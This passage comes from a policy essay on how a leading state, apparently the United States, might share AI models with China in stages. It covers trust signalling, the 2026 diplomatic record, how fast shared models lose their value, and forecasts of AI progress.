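With a discount factor of 0.9, the rival waits if the stakes grow by more than about 11% per step. If the stakes keep growing that fast, the rival will wait until the last step.

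Such a rival would pass every early test as reliably as a trustworthy one, so the leader would learn nothing from its good behaviour. In the example, *p* would still be 0.3 after 26 or even 100 passes.

A leader would not know whether its rival was patient or impulsive. Suppose the 70% chance of an untrustworthy rival is split equally between the two kinds. The impulsive kind passes the costlier test with probability 0.45 and the patient kind with probability 0.9. A long run of passes would practically rule out the impulsive kind, but it could never raise *p* above about 0.46, because the patient kind would look just like a trustworthy rival. *p* could reach 0.9 only if the leader had initially put the chance of a patient, untrustworthy rival at about 3% or less, and few governments would be that confident about a hostile state.

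Fast progress in AI gives a rival that plans to misuse its access more reason to wait, even if the leader never moves beyond API access. If the value of the leader's best model to the rival doubled every year and the steps came every three months, the stakes would grow by 19% per step without wider access. Good behaviour with this year's model would then be weaker evidence of how the rival would treat next year's.

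The rival's discount factor depends partly on how likely the leader seems to end the process. A perfectly patient rival that saw a 10% chance of the leader ending it before the next step would have a discount factor of 0.9. An unpredictable leader, like the United States after its sudden order of June 2026, would therefore give an untrustworthy rival more reason to take what it could early, which would reveal its intentions. But a trustworthy rival would also value the process less and invest less in it, so the leader could not rely on unpredictability to learn which kind of rival it faced.

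The formula leaves out two things that make the problem worse. A rival also benefits from access while it waits, and a rival that can misuse a model without the leader noticing can betray the leader both now and later.

In the 2019 roundtable, Wheeler proposes face-to-face meetings between leaders as a solution, arguing that they can create a bond strong enough that two leaders stop calculating the risk of betrayal and start reading each other's signals correctly. The evidence is thin. Only one of the three cases in *Trusting Enemies*, the United States and the Soviet Union under Gorbachev, produced both a bond and an agreement, and even there President Bush kept calculating risks after he and Gorbachev met at Malta in 1989. In a second case, the prime ministers of India and Pakistan came to trust each other, but Pakistan's military leaders sabotaged the result. Wheeler also acknowledges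 that a leader can fake a bond to lull the other into concessions, so a patient rival could still deceive the other side at a summit.

### Slower growth, costlier requests and domestic policy

One way for the leader to make early behaviour more informative is to raise the stakes more slowly. If an untrustworthy rival with a discount factor of 0.9 per step would gain ten times as much from betrayal at the end as at the beginning, the process would need at least 22 steps to make immediate betrayal more attractive than waiting for the end. If the rival would gain a hundred times as much, the process would need at least 44. AI progress may not leave time for so many steps.

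Moving slowly would not help if the final prize kept growing by more than 11% per step, however many steps there were. The leader could avoid this problem by naming, at the start, the model whose weights it might eventually transfer. That model would become less valuable to the rival as the rival's own models improved, so an untrustworthy rival would gain less by waiting. But a trustworthy rival would also find the offer less attractive and might give less in return.

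The leader could also learn more by asking more of the rival. In the invented example, the more demanding test only had to be harder for an untrustworthy rival to pass, not riskier for the leader. Yoder and Haynes list several possible signals of good intentions, including cutting offensive forces, passing up an easy chance to expand and joining an institution that restricts the state. A state that means to dominate others gives up more than a peaceful one by doing any of these. The leader could pair a modest offer of API access with a request of this kind, without exposing a more dangerous model.

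If the request were too demanding, however, many trustworthy rivals would refuse it. For example, if a trustworthy rival passes a test half the time and an untrustworthy one passes it a tenth of the time, two passes would raise *p* from 0.3 to above 0.9. But a trustworthy rival would pass both only a quarter of the time. A refusal would therefore be weak evidence of bad intentions, and the leader would do better to follow it with a smaller request than to end the process.

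Requests for larger sacrifices are also only a partial answer to Wheeler. A patient rival would comply if the weights were worth more to it than what it gave up. The requests would screen out such a rival only if the total sacrifice came close to the value of the weights, or if complying reduced its ability to exploit the weights later.

Evidence of a rival's intentions can also come from outside the exchange. Roseanne McManus and her co-authors argue in "The Domestic Sources of International Trust" that domestic policy is often more useful for building trust between rivals than foreign policy measures such as arms reductions. The reason, according to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, is that a government's choices at home can reveal its intentions abroad without exposing it to exploitation. Freeing political prisoners leaves a state in much the same position whatever its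 rival does, whereas cutting weapons leaves it worse off if the rival does not follow. A trustworthy but frightened government can therefore make a large domestic gesture when it would not dare to make an equally large concession abroad. This avoids part of the Goldilocks problem, because the gesture does not have to be small to be safe.

Gorbachev's release of the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in December 1986, a year before the INF Treaty, was one such gesture. A rival government might similarly let its scientists publish criticism of its military AI programme, or give a civilian regulator the power to stop that programme's most dangerous projects. Empowering the regulator would be especially persuasive if the armed forces openly resented it, since Bowen found that foreign officials tend to believe a leader who acts against powerful groups at home.

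Domestic policy is a less direct guide to how a state would use a foreign model, though. A government might restrict its own developers because it fears them, while still intending to use the leader's weights against the leader. Its reforms would be most informative if they came before the leader had offered anything, when the rival had no reason to stage them to impress the leader. The leader therefore has reason to watch the rival's domestic policy for some time before announcing the first step, and to use what it sees to set the initial value of *p*. Starting at 0.6 instead of 0.3 would reduce the number of more demanding tests needed from five to three, and the number of less demanding ones from 26 to 16.

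## What a rival could give in return

Asking more of a rival helps the leader only if the rival has something worth giving and the leader can check that it did. China could offer the United States at least six things in exchange for access to American models. The times and costs in the table are rough judgements.

| Possible return | What the leader can see | How soon | Cost to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
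| Limits on dangerous development | Laws, announcements and large new data centres, but not what the chips compute | The promise at once; compliance perhaps never without inspection | Very high if AI seems close to giving someone a decisive advantage |
| No theft of weights | Only the thefts that investigators discover and trace | Months or years later | High for a rival that is behind, low for one that has caught up |
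| Safety testing and disclosure | Test reports, which the leader can check on any model it can use | Days or weeks | Low to moderate, since results reveal strengths and flaws |
| Incident reports | The reports the rival sends, and some of the incidents it hides | Hours or days after an incident | Moderate: embarrassment, and clues about weaknesses |
| Inspection of data centres | Whatever the inspectors may examine | Probably a year or more of negotiation first | High, since inspectors could learn military and commercial secrets |
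| Access to the rival's own models | The models' answers, or their weights | At once | Low for published models, high for unreleased or military ones |

The United States would probably most like China to stop developing the most dangerous systems, such as AI that improves itself with little human supervision. Beijing could announce a ban within days, and a published law would be some evidence of its intentions. But satellites can show only a data centre's existence and rough size, not whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. A developer could also train on rented chips in a third country. Forethought's bargain, in which outsiders stop training frontier models in return for API access, depends on this kind of promise.

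A promise not to steal weights is also hard to judge, because attempts at theft could fall for other reasons. In September 2015, for example, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the hacking of companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported the next year that Chinese groups were breaking into fewer companies. However, the decline had begun in mid-2014, before the agreement, and Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces may explain part of it. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking its word.

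Safety test results are a more promising return because the leading state can repeat the tests. If a Chinese developer reports how well its model exploits software flaws, American testers with access to the model can check the result within days. British and American institutes ran such a test on Kimi K3 in July. But China would give up little by sharing results, so the United States would learn little about China's intentions. A developer could also submit a weaker model than the one its government uses.

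Incident reports are harder for a rival to share, since each one admits a failure, and the leader can't tell how many the rival withholds. Suppose that China conceals half of its serious incidents and that American intelligence independently learns of one in five. Each incident then has a 10% chance of being both concealed and discovered. The chance that the United States has caught at least one concealed incident is 27% after three incidents and 65% after ten. If serious incidents were rare, the United States might need years to find out whether China was reporting honestly. Even a missing report would not prove bad faith, because a Chinese company might have hidden the incident from Beijing too.

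China's most visible return might be to export more rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for electronics and weapons. In 2025 it restricted these exports in response to American tariffs. A year later the White House was still trying to get shipments back to normal, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). American importers would know within weeks whether more was arriving. A return outside AI would also fit Osgood's view that the other side should choose how to reciprocate. The United States would learn little from the shipments about how China would use a frontier model. But China could stop them about as easily as the United States could switch off an API, so neither side would be much more exposed than the other.

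### The diplomatic record of 2026

Talks can be a small return. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials value them for what they reveal about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but did not hold a second round under President Biden. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to try again at a summit in Beijing two years later.

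Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead an AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果*, a briefing from the Chinese Commerce Ministry. They held their first exchange during the trade round of September 20 to 23 and agreed to hold the next by the end of November. Including AI in the trade talks makes it easier to exchange concessions on AI for concessions on tariffs or rare earths, but it puts economic officials in charge of what is largely a security issue.

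After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, both governments announced the dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and the Chinese State Council calls them the AI Dialogue. The two descriptions quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are otherwise almost identical. The American name doesn't limit the talks to superintelligence, because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

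Neither government explained how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had publicly said by November 17 who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

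Chinese commentators noticed the same gap. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported that negotiators had been short of time in September and had left the details for November. Its article, republished by Wallstreetcn as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, urges the two states to agree first on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and then on which incidents each must report, how soon, with what information, and what happens if one fails to report. Such rules would make the channel much more useful for judging intentions. If the United States discovered an incident that China should have reported within two days, for example, it could count the silence as a broken commitment.

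On November 10, Bessent said the two sides would also share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by the law professor Gilad Abiri, still described it as due that month. Abiri suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

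Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that day that he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

The most specific promise became public a day later. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Bessent describes an agreement that neither military should launch a major operation without human involvement. This is broader than Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.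 A foreign government could hardly tell whether an officer had weighed a decision or merely approved what a program recommended. Armed forces also have their own reasons to keep control of their weapons, so both sides probably gave up little by making the promise.

Meanwhile, the United States was adding restrictions. In late October, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying products and services from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and to remove any already on their computer systems. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), a report by the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, cites an American government notice that gave data security and supply chain risks among the reasons. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including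 those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

By early December, the two states had agreed to talk, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep people involved in major military operations. None of these commitments required either side to give up a capability or reveal something it would rather hide, though such agreements can be worth having, as the 1963 hotline was. The incident channel will produce a real concession when one government uses it to report a failure of its own that the other did not know about. The clearest concession on AI so far came from outside the dialogue, when the US Commerce Department said in January that it would consider licences for some advanced chip exports to China case by case.

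### Chinese open weights as a concession

Chinese developers already give Americans access to many of their models. People's Daily Online reports that Microsoft offers DeepSeek's R1 to its cloud customers and that Amazon offers Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Meta reportedly used Alibaba's Qwen while training its own model.

In some respects, Chinese releases of model weights are better unilateral initiatives than most of Osgood's examples. The developer acts first and demands nothing in return. Anyone can verify the release by downloading the file, and the developer can't take it back. If the United States published the weights of a frontier model, people would see it as a significant gesture.

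The releases lack the declared purpose of reducing tension that Osgood described. Chinese companies mostly publish weights to win users in a market where they compete heavily on price. In September, DeepSeek charged $3.96 per million tokens (word fragments) of output from its higher-end V4 Pro model, about a fifth of the $20 that Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 5.5. Publishing weights also lets a company that is short of chips reach customers who have their own. Even if China meant to dominate the United States, it would have the same commercial reasons to allow the releases, so they reveal roughly as little about intentions as Khrushchev's halt to bomber production did.

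A defender of the releases could answer that Beijing chose to allow them when it could have kept its companies' best work at home, and that foreigners benefit from this restraint whatever the companies' motives are. Foreigners do benefit, but the releases have done little to reduce tension. Bessent speaks of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using, and wants American laboratories to keep their lead as a defence against them.

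The accounts by Tech Policy Press and the Jamestown Foundation suggest that Beijing may also be about to change course, though Chinese companies were still publishing models as strong as Kimi K3 in July.

If China did close its best models, the United States would have trouble knowing why. China might be keeping dangerous abilities away from criminals, which would help both countries, or it might be hiding a military advantage. The United States could learn more by asking to test the closed models through an API. A government that had closed them for safety would lose little by agreeing, far less than one hiding an advantage would. Refusal would still be only weak evidence of a hidden advantage, since even a well-meaning government might fear that American hackers would learn something from the tests.

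Beijing could also use open releases for the kind of initiative Osgood described. It might announce that no Chinese company would publish the weights of a large model until independent testers had reported on its dangers, and invite the United States to respond however it liked. Delays would cost Chinese companies money, and foreigners could check every release against its report.

### What each side's analysts would exchange

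The Toda Peace Institute, a research organisation in Tokyo, argues for a "reassurance spiral", in which each reassuring act makes the next one easier. It is the current policy proposal closest to GRIT. Diplomacy in 2026 gives the idea some support, because the two governments went from a promise of talks in May to an incident channel in September and a statement on military AI in November. But their actions on chips and software went the other way, and a spiral made only of statements could end as soon as one side wanted something the other refused to give.

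MacCarthy and Schonander (July 2026) want technical exchanges but would not offer access to American models. That would rule out even the first stage of sharing, API access. The two states could still trade like for like, such as one testing method for another, with little risk to either. But China would have no reason to make a concession as large as accepting inspections or halting dangerous development in return for a testing method.

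In the Council on Foreign Relations article, McGuire favours narrow talks combined with maximum pressure. The events of November partly support this view, since pressure evidently did not prevent diplomacy. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit, but Xi still went ahead with the meeting and, by Bessent's account, agreed to the statement on military AI. There is less evidence that pressure can produce substantial concessions, since nothing China agreed to in 2026 required it to slow its own programme.

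The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, wants serious talks about loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape human direction. Yuyuan Tantian also gives this danger a prominent place on its agenda. Such talks require relatively little trust between the two states, because an escaped model could harm both. But even a hostile government would want help stopping such a model, so a prompt warning from one would be useful but would not be much evidence of good intentions. The talks could reduce accidents without bringing the United States closer to sharing its models.

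Chinese analysts tend to ask for a more predictable relationship. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability last. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, where Xiao Qian is a leading AI specialist, has held unofficial talks with Brookings on AI and national security since 2019. Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, also in Beijing, warns in the People's Daily Online report that chip controls could raise costs and fragment supply chains. Analysts with these concerns might value looser chip controls more than API access.

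### Whether China would want access it could lose

China's response to American chips suggests that it might not want to depend on an American API. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced AI chip that China can buy under licence, but Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few of them while China builds up its own chip industry. Bessent has an interest in showing that the administration's policy is firm, and there could be other reasons for the weak demand. Still, a government that hesitates to depend on American chips would have more reason to hesitate over an American API, because a buyer keeps a chip after a dispute, whereas an API user can lose access in an afternoon, as foreign customers of Anthropic did in June 2026.

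China may also have little need of ordinary API access. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as cited by People's Daily Online, put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March in the Arena ratings, which are based on which answers users prefer. A Chinese hospital would gain little by switching to a slightly better model that cost five times as much and could be turned off by a foreign government. But in July's test of hacking ability, Kimi K3 fell far behind the best closed models. The American models China would most want are therefore probably the ones the United States would be most reluctant to offer.

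Some benefits, however, would last after access ended. Under China Books Review's proposal, for example, important Chinese firms could use Mythos to find flaws in their own code, and any flaws they fixed would stay fixed. China would not have to depend on the model or give up its own programme. Beijing would worry more about secrecy, because Anthropic's engineers would run the tests and see the weaknesses before anyone repaired them. China might limit the first tests to widely used software, or to firms whose systems matter less to its security.

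In return, the United States could ask for steady shipments of rare earths, or for reports on a defined class of AI incidents. It could stop the tests if China did not deliver, and China could stop the shipments or reports just as easily. A halt to dangerous development would be worth far more to the United States, but China is unlikely to agree to one in exchange for a service it could lose the next day.

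## Whether AI progress leaves time for the stages

American engineers could start testing Chinese code, and China could start shipping more rare earths, within weeks of a deal. A sequence that ended in weight transfer would take much longer, and developers in both states would keep improving their models the whole time. Whether it could finish depends on three clocks:

- The *evidence clock* is the time one step takes to teach the leader something about the rival.
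- The *value clock* is the time a shared model stays worth having. It runs out when the rival can get something about as good elsewhere.
- The *power clock* is the time left before AI makes the balance of power between the two states hard to reverse.

Let *s* be the length of a step, *v* the useful life of the model the leader shares in it, *n* the number of steps and *T* the time left on the power clock. Staged sharing fails if either of these is true:

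*s* > *v*

*n* × *s* > *T*

If *s* exceeds *v*, the rival loses nothing when the leader withdraws the model, so it has no reason to behave well for the rest of the step. If *n* × *s* exceeds *T*, one state pulls decisively ahead before the leader has enough evidence to justify the last step. Shortening the steps reduces *s* but usually increases *n*, because each step yields less evidence. At three months a step, the five demanding tests in the earlier example would take 15 months, and the 26 easy ones would take six and a half years.

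### How long a step takes

Three months is an assumption, but it roughly matches the pace of the US-China AI dialogue in 2026, when the steps involved only talk. Sharing a model would add a security review beforehand and a waiting period afterwards, while the rival used it.

The wait between stages could be long because misuse is often discovered late. Suppose that investigators take six months on average to discover a case of misuse, and that they have the same chance of discovering an undiscovered case each week. They would have found only 4% of cases after one week, 39% after three months and 86% after a year. A leader that judged each step after three months would usually do so before most of the misuse had been discovered.

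Evidence that arrives late is still useful. The leader would still be learning about the first step during the fourth. But it would always know least about the most recent steps, which also have the highest stakes. A careful leader would have to add a long pause before transferring weights, to wait for evidence about those steps.

### How long a shared model stays worth having

Most estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI compare closed models, which users can reach only through a developer's service, with open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the leading open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, a difference in ability about as large as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the lag had widened slightly since October 2025.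 A Mozilla report also put the lag at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

A four-month lag means that the best open model today scores as well as the best closed model did four months ago. Today's best closed model may score much higher. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of general ability, matching a GPT version released 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. If the lag held steady, an open model would match Fable 5 three to four months after Fable 5's release, and API access to Fable 5 would then be much less attractive.

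The lag between open-weight and closed models is longer for some abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in July that open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months in 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured the same kind of gap with a different index. *how far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post drawing on 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare their models for public questions, so the private tests are probably the better guide to what a rival would gain from the leader's model.

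Other reports give the gap as a difference in scores. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, after an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3% by October. These percentages are of little use for estimating the value clock, because the last few points on a test can take longer to gain than all the points before them.

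The gap may now be growing. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind, and pointed to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. All these figures compare publicly available models, and either government may have access to better ones. Still, a reasonable estimate is that a new American model would stay worth having for four to ten months, depending on what China wanted it for.

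The price of a given level of AI performance falls even faster than rivals catch up. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks. In January 2025, answering a question from a test of PhD-level science with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. On average, the price of a given level of performance fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The decline was fastest just after a model first reached that level, at 66% a quarter, and slowed to 32% a quarter two years later.

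If prices fall at the average rate, a service that would cost China $100 million at the start of a three-month step would cost $53 million at the end and about $4 million after five steps. The drop matters most for ordinary work in hospitals or offices, where China could switch to a cheaper supplier, and less for an ability that no Chinese model has, since China could not buy that from anyone else.

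Newer American models would also make the shared one seem outdated. Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. At that rate, a single developer would release about seven models during one three-month step. Many releases are cheaper or specialised versions, and Neon ranked only third overall, so the frontier moves more slowly than the number of releases suggests. But a rival that had accepted access to a particular model could reasonably complain before the step ended that it was no longer getting the best one.

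A three-month step therefore only just fits within the useful life of a new model. A step that depended on inspecting data centres would not fit, because negotiating the inspections alone could take more than a year. No model would stay attractive through all five demanding tests, so the leader would have to replace it with a newer one at least once and probably two or three times.

### What withholding gains when the rival will soon catch up

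If a rival will have an equally good model in six months anyway, a leader gains only six months by withholding its own. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this situation mathematically. The paper concerns the public release of a model's weights, but much of it applies to sharing with one state. Its central point is that withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get something comparable. A state can instead develop its own model, steal or distil one, buy access through intermediaries, or download a foreign release.

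Commey treats the arrival of a substitute as random, with the same chance in every week that the rival is still waiting. If the rival needs an average time *a* to get one, the chance that it still has none after time *t* is

e^(−*t*/*a*)

This is also the share of the model's usefulness that the leader can expect to add by handing the model over at time *t*. The table gives the formula's values for the range of lags above.

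| Average time for the rival to get a substitute | Expected share of the model's usefulness left after one three-month step | After five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 47% | 2% |
| 6 months | 61% | 8% |
| 10 months | 74% | 22% |

Suppose the leader chose a model at the start of the sequence and promised to transfer its weights at the end, to stop a patient rival from waiting for an ever larger prize. By the time the rival had passed five tests, the weights would probably be worth less than a quarter of their original value.

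Sharing can also shorten the time a rival needs to get a substitute. In Commey's model, the rates of independent routes add up, so a rival with several routes can expect a substitute sooner than it would by any one of them. If China needed an average of 10 months to develop an equivalent model by itself and 15 months by distillation alone, it would need an average of 6 months using both routes. API access opens the distillation route, or at least widens it, so the expected wait becomes shorter once the first stage begins.

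Withholding a model is most useful when the leader uses the time. A leader might withhold a model that is good at hacking while its power companies and banks repair the flaws the model finds. If the rival needs an average time *a* to get a substitute and the defenders need an average time *b* to finish the repairs, the chance that the defenders finish first is *a*/(*a* + *b*), however long the leader withholds the model. With six months for the rival and three for the defenders, the chance is two-thirds. In an example from Commey, the defenders need two years and the adversary three months, so the chance is one in nine. The leader would do better to hire more engineers than to delay the next step.

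The model simplifies by assuming that a rival catches up at a completely random time. Real developers improve steadily, so a rival six months behind will probably catch up in roughly six months. Commey also warns that the lag between release dates differs from the time a particular state needs to get a usable substitute. A rival short of chips might match the leader's model on a benchmark but be unable to run many copies of its own. Hosted access would then keep some of its value as a source of computing power.

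### How much time is left on the power clock

The best evidence on how fast the frontier is moving comes from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and reviewing internal data. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, although they would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the measurement behind this estimate. Scores on Anthropic's version of a standard capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, so one year now brings about two years of progress at the earlier rate. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped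 to 1.4.

METR guesses that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, by helping with the research. If so, progress could feed on itself, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop it from accelerating further. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.)

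According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative because it might help other developers speed up. The precaution is reasonable, but it means a rival government cannot see how much time is left. The leading state might push to move through the stages quickly because it knows time is short, while the rival might suspect that the urgency is a trick.

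Faster progress also changes how long a shared model stays worth having, and the effect depends on who speeds up. Suppose China is six months behind, measured at the old pace. If American developers doubled their pace for a year and Chinese developers did not, China would then need 18 months to reach the point the American frontier had reached by the end of that year. A shared model would stay worth having for much longer, but the balance of power would also be much closer to tipping. If both doubled their pace, China would be only three months behind, and a shared model would no longer be worth having by the end of a three-month step.

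METR's report led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, to shorten its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Their separate methods give dates for its arrival between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. They also see a 35 to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually every task.

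Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, expects a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation, but also about a 20% chance that, before 2029, AI progress would explode and produce systems better than any human expert. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Patel's own view has moved in between, to superintelligence by 2030.

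The AI Futures Project's record is a reason for caution about its new date. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved the median date for automating a company's programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the group's forecasts very little, but the group made a large revision three months later. It had also overestimated the speed of progress before. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. However, the November revision responded to new data from inside a leading laboratory. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI is now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which had a less than 4% chance in even the most aggressive version of their model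 three months earlier.

A government that shares AI in stages over several years would have to plan around forecasts that can move by a year or more in a single quarter, so it could not know at the start how many stages it would have time for.

### What the forecasts imply for the sequence

The table assumes that the sequence begins in January 2027. Eight steps is roughly the average for a trustworthy rival facing the demanding tests, and 85 is the average for one facing the easy tests, if the leader continues after failures.

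| Number of steps | End date at three months a step | Longest step that would finish by the end of 2027 | Longest step that would finish by the start of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | March 2028 | 10 weeks | 2 years and 7 months |
| 8 | End of 2028 | 6 weeks | 1 year and 7 months |
| 26 | Mid-2033 | 2 weeks | 6 months |
| 85 | Early 2048 | 4 days | 8 weeks |

If the AI Futures Project is right and the power clock stops when the first superhuman AI researcher arrives, the leader would not have time for even five demanding tests. It could finish four at most, and only two if that researcher arrived in mid-2027. It would still be sharing only through an API or hosting in its own cloud, so it could stop without having given away any weights.

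If Erdil's median is right, there would be ample time for the demanding tests and enough for 26 easy ones. Only the 85-step version would take too long. But Erdil also estimates a one-in-five chance of an explosion in AI progress before 2029, so a government that shared this outlook should still prefer a sequence it could finish within two years.

It is also unclear whether the balance of power would become irreversible so early. An AI that does research better than any human does not by itself sink submarines or build factories, and turning better software into military power would take time. If the balance stayed reversible for two years after a breakthrough in mid-2027, the leader would have time for ten three-month steps. But the sequence could also end earlier than any forecast of the technology suggests, if a state expected its rival to cross the threshold first and acted before that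 happened.

Theft could also happen before the stages are complete. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. If the leader could not protect its weights, it would have little left to offer at the last stage, and the rival would have little reason to pass five tests to get them.

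### A standing right to models of a fixed age

A leader could promise the rival a standing right to use any American frontier model once it reached a certain age, such as three months, rather than tying its promises to particular models. The rival would get access to each model automatically, so the two sides would not have to renegotiate after every release and the arrangement would outlast any single model. The leader could start with API access and later extend the right to hosted copies or weights.

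A right to receive each new model within three months would keep the shared models current. It would also give the rival less reason to race, steal or attack, because the rival would know it would never be more than three months behind. If three months were too short for the leader to gain an irreversible advantage, the right might even prevent the leader from ever gaining one. The leader would also have something to suspend at any time, since the rival would always be waiting for the next model.

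A right to the leader's models once they reach a set age helps the rival only if that age is shorter than the rival's lag. A right to year-old models would give China nothing, because its developers already have better ones. Six-month-old models would be useless for abilities where China is four months behind, so the leader would have to offer models that were almost new.

The leading state would also be sharing more capable systems over time. At the pace METR estimates, each year of the arrangement would bring about as much progress as two years did before. If an American company built a superhuman AI researcher in September 2027 and China had a right to three-month-old models, China would get one in December. The United States would have promised this before either state knew what such a system could do. An untrustworthy rival would also have another reason to wait before breaking the agreement,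 since later models would be more capable.

The leader could exempt models above some level of danger, such as those able to do AI research without human help. That would make the promise safer but remove its main benefit, because the exempted models would be the ones most likely to determine which state gained the advantage. A rival would expect this and continue its own programme. It would also worry about how the leader measured a model's age. If age were counted from public release, a developer could keep its best system for internal use and the count would never begin.

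A standing right is therefore a good way to keep an exchange of moderately capable models going, but it is a very large commitment if it covers every model. The leader could limit it by offering the right for a year at a time and only over an API, though the rival would then rely on access that the leader might not renew.

### Giving away old weights

Obsolescence has one advantage for the leader, because giving a rival the weights of an old model adds almost nothing to the rival's power once it has an equivalent model of its own. According to Commey's analysis, withholding a model from a state that already has an adequate substitute does not reduce that state's capability, and may deprive defenders elsewhere of a useful tool. A leader worried that it could not reverse a weight transfer could wait until the weights were harmless.

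The gift would then be worth less to the rival, and it would be a weaker signal of the leader's intentions, since even a leader that planned to dominate its rival would give away worthless weights. The rival would also have no reason to offer much in return. If it already had a better model, it would be unlikely to open its data centres to inspectors in exchange for an inferior one.

An old model's weights might not be as harmless to share as benchmarks suggest. Commey points out that a model can be an adequate substitute for another at one task, such as finding software flaws, but not at a different task, such as carrying out an intrusion without human help. The gap between results on public and private tests suggests that a leader could easily overestimate how far its rival had caught up. Before giving away an old model, the leader would need to compare it with the rival's model on each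 dangerous task, preferably using tests that neither developer had seen.

Sharing old weights would be a reasonable opening gesture because the transfer is permanent, anyone can check the weights, and the leader gives up little. But weight transfer would then come first instead of last, and the difficult decision would be about access to the newest models.

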